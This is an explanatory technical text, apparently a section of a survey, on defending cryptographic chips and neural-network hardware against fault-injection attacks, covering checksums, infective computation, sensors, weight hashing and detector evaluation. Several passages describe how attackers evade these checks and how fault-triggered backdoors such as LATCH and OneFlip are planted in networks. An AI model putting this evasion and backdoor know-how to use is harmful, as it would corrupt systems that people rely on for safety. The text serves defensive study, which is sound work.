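Boscher, Naciri and Prouff (2007), in *CRT RSA Algorithm Protected Against Fault Attacks*, point out that some cards don't have their own public key, so they can't run the check. The check also fails against safe-error attacks on multiplications whose results the device discards. Their solution uses those results in the check.

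In the earlier RSA example, the device signs the message 9 with d = 103, or 1100111 in binary. The multiplications for the 1s produce the signature, 9¹⁰³. Those for the 0s produce 9²⁴, because 24 is 0011000 in binary, the opposite of d. The device also squares 9 seven times, which gives 9¹²⁸. Since 1 + 103 + 24 = 128, the following must hold:

9 × 9¹⁰³ × 9²⁴ = 9¹²⁸ (mod 143)

The left side is 9 × 113 × 27, which leaves a remainder of 3, as does 9¹²⁸. A fault in any of the seven multiplications breaks the equation, so the attacker sees an error whether the digit of d is 0 or 1. The proof assumes only one fault per signature.

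A neural network's multiplications and additions obey similar equations. If a layer has an extra neuron whose weight for each input is the sum of the other neurons' weights for that input, its result before the activation function must equal the sum of theirs.

In the invented controller, neuron A has the weights 1 and −1, and B has −1 and 1, so the extra neuron has the weights 0 and 0. For the reading 2 and 1, A and B calculate 1 and −1, which add up to 0, the same as the extra neuron's output. If the processor skips A's first product, they add up to −2. If the stored weight of B changes from −1 to 1, they add up to 4. The check therefore catches both transient and persistent faults, and in a layer of 1,000 neurons it adds about 0.1% more multiplications.

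It does not cover the activation function or the final choice of the highest score, and attackers have successfully disturbed both. With floating-point numbers, the device must also tolerate small rounding differences, so it misses small errors.

### Error-detecting codes

The simplest error-detecting code is a parity bit, which records whether a byte has an odd or even number of 1s. Parity suits ciphers because the parity of an XOR is the XOR of its inputs' parities, so a circuit can predict the parity of a result and compare it with the actual parity. An S-box can store a parity bit with each entry.

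One faulty gate can corrupt several bits further along the circuit, and a parity check misses the error if the number of corrupted bits is even. *Impeccable Circuits* (2020) describes how to build cipher circuits that limit this spread. These circuits are guaranteed to detect every fault the chosen code covers, wherever and whenever it occurs, including in the control logic.

Remainders work better than parity for checking the multiplications and additions in a neural network. A neuron's calculation 5 × 7 + 2 × 4 = 43 can be checked by repeating it with the remainders after division by 3. This gives 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4, which leaves a remainder of 1, as does 43. If a fault flips the bit worth 8 and turns 43 into 35, the remainder becomes 2. One flipped bit changes a number by a power of two, which is never divisible by 3, so this check catches every single-bit error in the result. It misses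 about a third of completely random errors, and rounding makes it unsuitable for floating-point numbers.

Error-correcting codes also protect stored weights, as they do on graphics cards, though Rowhammer attacks have exposed their limits. Horvath and colleagues note that chips for small devices often lack error-correcting memory, and that a concentrated electromagnetic pulse can corrupt more bits than the usual codes can handle.

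### Infective computation

Infective computation removes the yes-or-no check that an attacker might skip. The device always returns a ciphertext, but a fault scrambles it so that it reveals nothing about the key.

The version that Gierlichs and colleagues proposed in 2012 mixes real rounds of the cipher with dummy rounds. A dummy round starts from a secret number β and uses a special key that turns β back into β. After each round, the device updates the cipher's state:

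state = state ⊕ dummy result ⊕ β

Without a fault, the dummy result equals β, so the two cancel out. If β is 5 and a fault changes the dummy result to 6, the device XORs 5 ⊕ 6 = 3 into the state, and the remaining rounds spread the error. The device also performs each real round twice and similarly feeds any difference between the two results into the state.

Researchers soon found an attack on the scheme, which they published in 2013. *Destroying Fault Invariant with Randomization* (Tupsamudre, Bisht and Mukhopadhyay, 2014) described a further weakness and proposed a repair. The repaired version replaces the state with a random value that has never depended on the key. *A Note on the Security of CHES 2014 Symmetric Infective Countermeasure* then examined this version, focusing on the number of rounds the program executes. According to Dobraunig and colleagues, the attacks known on the repaired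 version before their own, SIFA, skipped or altered instructions.

*Countermeasures Against High-Order Fault-Injection Attacks on CRT-RSA* (2014) argues that every checking protection for RSA has an infective equivalent, and vice versa.

Infection, which scrambles the output when a fault occurs, would often achieve the attacker's goal on a neural network. If a fault disturbs a car's camera system while a stop sign is in view, scrambling the scores makes the system report a random sign. A motor carries out a random command, whereas a random ciphertext is harmless because the receiver can reject it and the attacker learns nothing from it.

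Scrambling could still help keep weights secret. It would stop SNIFF, which needs exact probabilities, but not the safe-error attack, for which any change in the scores is enough.

### Random delays

A device can insert random pauses or dummy operations so that the attacker doesn't know when the target operation will happen. If the operation is equally likely to happen at any of 100 moments, a glitch that always works when timed correctly will succeed on average once in 100 attempts at a fixed time.

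Delays can protect a correct answer better than they protect a key, because someone stealing a key can keep trying. Delays would also make LATCH, a backdoor triggered by a fault, less reliable, because the fault has to hit a particular calculation.

A random delay helps only if it comes between the event the attacker uses for timing and the operation under attack. Horvath and colleagues timed their pulses using radio emissions from the graphics processor, so a pause before those emissions would not have disrupted their timing. They recommend random delays before each layer, and note that the boards' irregular timing already has some of this effect.

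Delays do little against faults that need no precise timing, such as the persistent faults on the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2. Real-time systems also have limited time for delays.

### Sensors

Smart cards have long contained sensors for light, voltage and temperature. These sensors carry over well to AI hardware because they react to the disturbance itself, whatever the chip is calculating. Dobraunig and colleagues explain that research has nevertheless moved towards managing the effects of faults, because attackers keep finding new ways to cause faults.

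A sensor detects only certain disturbances within a limited area. Designers can put sensors throughout a smart card's single chip, but a Jetson board stores a model's weights in separate memory chips, which a sensor inside the processor may not cover. Horvath and colleagues recommend sensors and shielding around the memory connections. Sensors can also miss faults within the area they cover, as the electromagnetic sensors in the AES circuit did at high clock speeds.

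Responding to an alarm is a harder problem. A smart card can erase its key or lock itself after several alarms, although Dobraunig and colleagues warn that an unstable power supply can trigger false ones, particularly in contactless cards. A robot that restarts may drop what it is holding, and a car has to hand control to the driver or stop somewhere safe. An attacker who only wants to disable the device can set off the sensor.

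### Hashing the weights

A cryptographic hash function turns any amount of data into a short number, called a digest, that changes unpredictably if even one bit of the data changes. Since a network's weights stay the same after training, a device can hash them in memory and compare the result with a trusted copy of the digest.

Checking the stored weights against a digest catches persistent faults of any size, including a single flipped bit, but misses transient ones. When a laser changes a weight on its way from Flash to the processor, the stored weight remains correct, so the digest still matches. A glitch during a multiplication doesn't change the stored weights either. Boscher and colleagues describe a similar limit on smart cards, where codes and hashes protect stored inputs well but software usually has to protect the intermediate values.

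The cost depends on how often the device checks. SmolVLA, the robot controller in the Jetson experiments, takes up about 1 gigabyte with 16-bit weights and produces a plan every 0.63 seconds. A language model reads nearly all its weights for every token, and Horvath and colleagues measured about 20 milliseconds per token for a model with a billion parameters. For a 1-gigabyte model, these figures give the following estimates:

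| When the device hashes the weights | Extra memory traffic per second | How long a persistent fault can last |
|---|---|---|
| Before every token | 50 gigabytes | One token |
| Before every robot plan | 1.6 gigabytes | One plan |
| Once a minute | 0.017 gigabytes | A minute, or about 95 plans |

Hashing the weights before every token would double the traffic for reading them. A processor that hashes 1 gigabyte per second would also need a full second for each check, which is longer than the robot has between plans. Checking once a minute would add little load, but the robot arm made its most violent movements in less than a second, so they could be over before the next check.

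Hashing the weights once, immediately after loading, adds very little overhead and would have caught all the corrupted loads in the robot experiment before the arm moved. If the software converts the weights to another format while loading them, as it did on the larger Jetson board, the trusted digest has to be computed from the converted weights and their scale factors. The device should also hash the program, since one of the graphics-card attacks changed a mathematics library and left the weights unchanged.

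Horvath and colleagues suggest checking only the most sensitive layers or hashing while the device is idle, but they do not test either measure. An attacker who knows which layers the device checks could target the others.

Simple checksums take less computation than hashes. RADAR, which Breier and colleagues summarise, stores a 2-bit checksum for each group of weights. On ResNet-18 it detected 96.1% of the faults, with about 1% more computation and 5.6 kilobytes of extra memory. That amount of memory implies roughly 500 weights per group. But a 2-bit checksum has only four possible values, so a group of random data would pass about one time in four. An attacker who knows the groups might also find two bit flips whose effects on the checksum cancel out. HASHTAG, a similar system, uses cryptographic hashes instead.

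### Reference inputs and activation counts

In *Deterministic and Statistical Strategies to Protect ANNs against Fault Injection Attacks* (2021), Köylü, Reinbrecht and colleagues tested two detectors that need no changes to the network. They simulated 1, 5 or 10 random faults in the weights and biases of three image classifiers.

The first detector regularly runs the network on a stored reference picture and compares all 1,000 output probabilities with the stored correct ones. Any difference indicates a fault. In tests, it caught every harmful fault except one, with no false alarms. But the researchers used each test picture as its own reference, so a fault that changed the answer was almost certain to show up. On a real device, the reference differs from what the camera sees, and a fault can affect one picture and not the other. A single random fault in AlexNet changed the output for a given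 picture only 66% of the time.

The check takes as long as an ordinary inference and misses transient faults that occur between checks. An attacker who knows the reference picture could target a weight that doesn't affect the model's output for that picture, such as one attached to a neuron whose activation is zero.

The second detector measures the share of neurons in each layer that have an activation above zero. In AlexNet's first layer, for example, 100,000 active neurons out of 290,400 would be a rate of 34.4%. The detector raises an alarm if a layer's rate is too far from its average, in some versions by more than three standard deviations. It adds less than 2% to the computing time and also detects transient faults that last long enough to affect the counts.

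Köylü and colleagues report that it covers more than 96% of the faults that change the answer. Their definition of coverage, however, also counts undetected faults that do no harm. With one fault in AlexNet, only 1.7% of the answers changed, so a device with no detector at all would score 98.3%. The last column of the table gives the share of harmful faults the detector caught, calculated from their results:

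| Network | Random faults | Answers changed | Reported coverage | Harmful faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1.7% | 99.2% | 53% |
| AlexNet | 10 | 14% | 96.9% | 78% |
| VGG | 1 | 2.2% | 99.2% | 64% |
| VGG | 10 | 16.4% | 96.9% | 81% |
| GoogleNet | 1 | 3% | 99.7% | 90% |
| GoogleNet | 10 | 23.8% | 98.5% | 94% |

The figures for single faults are rough because each is based on 30 or fewer harmful faults. The detector also raised false alarms on 1.6% to 3.8% of pictures processed without faults. At 30 pictures a second, even the lower rate means a false alarm about every two seconds. Köylü and colleagues suggest running the reference picture after each alarm to confirm it, but this check would also dismiss real alarms about transient faults.

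The paper does not test the detectors against an attacker who knows about them. It mentions that such an attacker could disable the second detector by raising the number of warnings needed for an alarm above the number of layers. The attacker could also choose faults that barely change the counts. Faults in the last layers are hard to detect because they have few later layers to spread to, and OneFlip plants its backdoor by changing one weight in the last layer.

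### Limits on values and training

A range limit is a simple protection against enormous numbers. The developer records the largest activation in each layer during normal use, and the device reduces any larger value to that limit. If the limit is 6, an activation of 10³⁰ becomes 6 and can no longer outweigh all the others. The developer has to handle NaN separately, because the test "greater than 6" is false for NaN and leaves it unchanged.

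Köylü and colleagues cite a protection that modifies AlexNet's activation functions and reaches 95.3% coverage against bit faults that lower accuracy by 21.6%. If coverage means the same thing for this protection as for their own detector, the protection prevented about 78% of the harm, the same share their detector caught with ten faults. An attacker can get past a range limit by using values that occur normally. LATCH, for example, mostly used 127, a valid value for an 8-bit activation.

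Integer weights have a limited range, which helped some networks survive an electromagnetic pulse but did not stop the bit-flip attack. Breier and colleagues also cite radiation tests in which a network with 1-bit weights was about 39% less sensitive to faults than a floating-point version, although errors in the 1-bit network were somewhat more likely to change its answer.

Developers can also train a network to tolerate faults, for instance by injecting random errors during training. Retraining worked well for the networks that imitated part of AES, even when tested against every possible error in a single weight or bias, which is more demanding than testing a random sample. But retraining requires the original training data, which a company using someone else's network may not have.

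Making a network smaller can make it more sensitive to bit flips. In the study of selective redundancy, removing unneeded weights had this effect, presumably because fewer weights were left to compensate.

### Laboratory evaluation

Independent laboratories test smart cards under Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation. A laboratory attacks the card and gives each successful attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and number of cards it required. It scores finding the attack separately from repeating it, then adds the two scores. The higher the score of the easiest successful attack, the higher the card's rating.

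This scoring system could work for neural networks too. Finding the attack on the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 would score high because the search for suitable settings was long, while repeating it would score much lower. Deciding what counts as success would be harder. An attacker either obtains a card's key or doesn't, but a fault may lower a classifier's accuracy by only a few percentage points, and whether that matters depends on what the classifier is for.

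The French research institute CEA-Leti argues in *Tighter AI requirements call for new safety and security assessment tools* that the European AI Act prepares the way for certifying AI systems, and that certification first requires methods for evaluating them. The institute wants to develop test protocols for neural networks on Cortex-M microcontrollers with Flash memory, using theoretical analysis, laser attacks and simulation.

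Simulation is necessary because testing every bit of a larger network with a laser could take years, but it has to include the restrictions of the real equipment.

A laboratory would also have to test the protections against an attacker who knows how they work. For the detectors by Köylü and colleagues, it would give the testers the reference picture and the alarm thresholds, then let them choose the faults.
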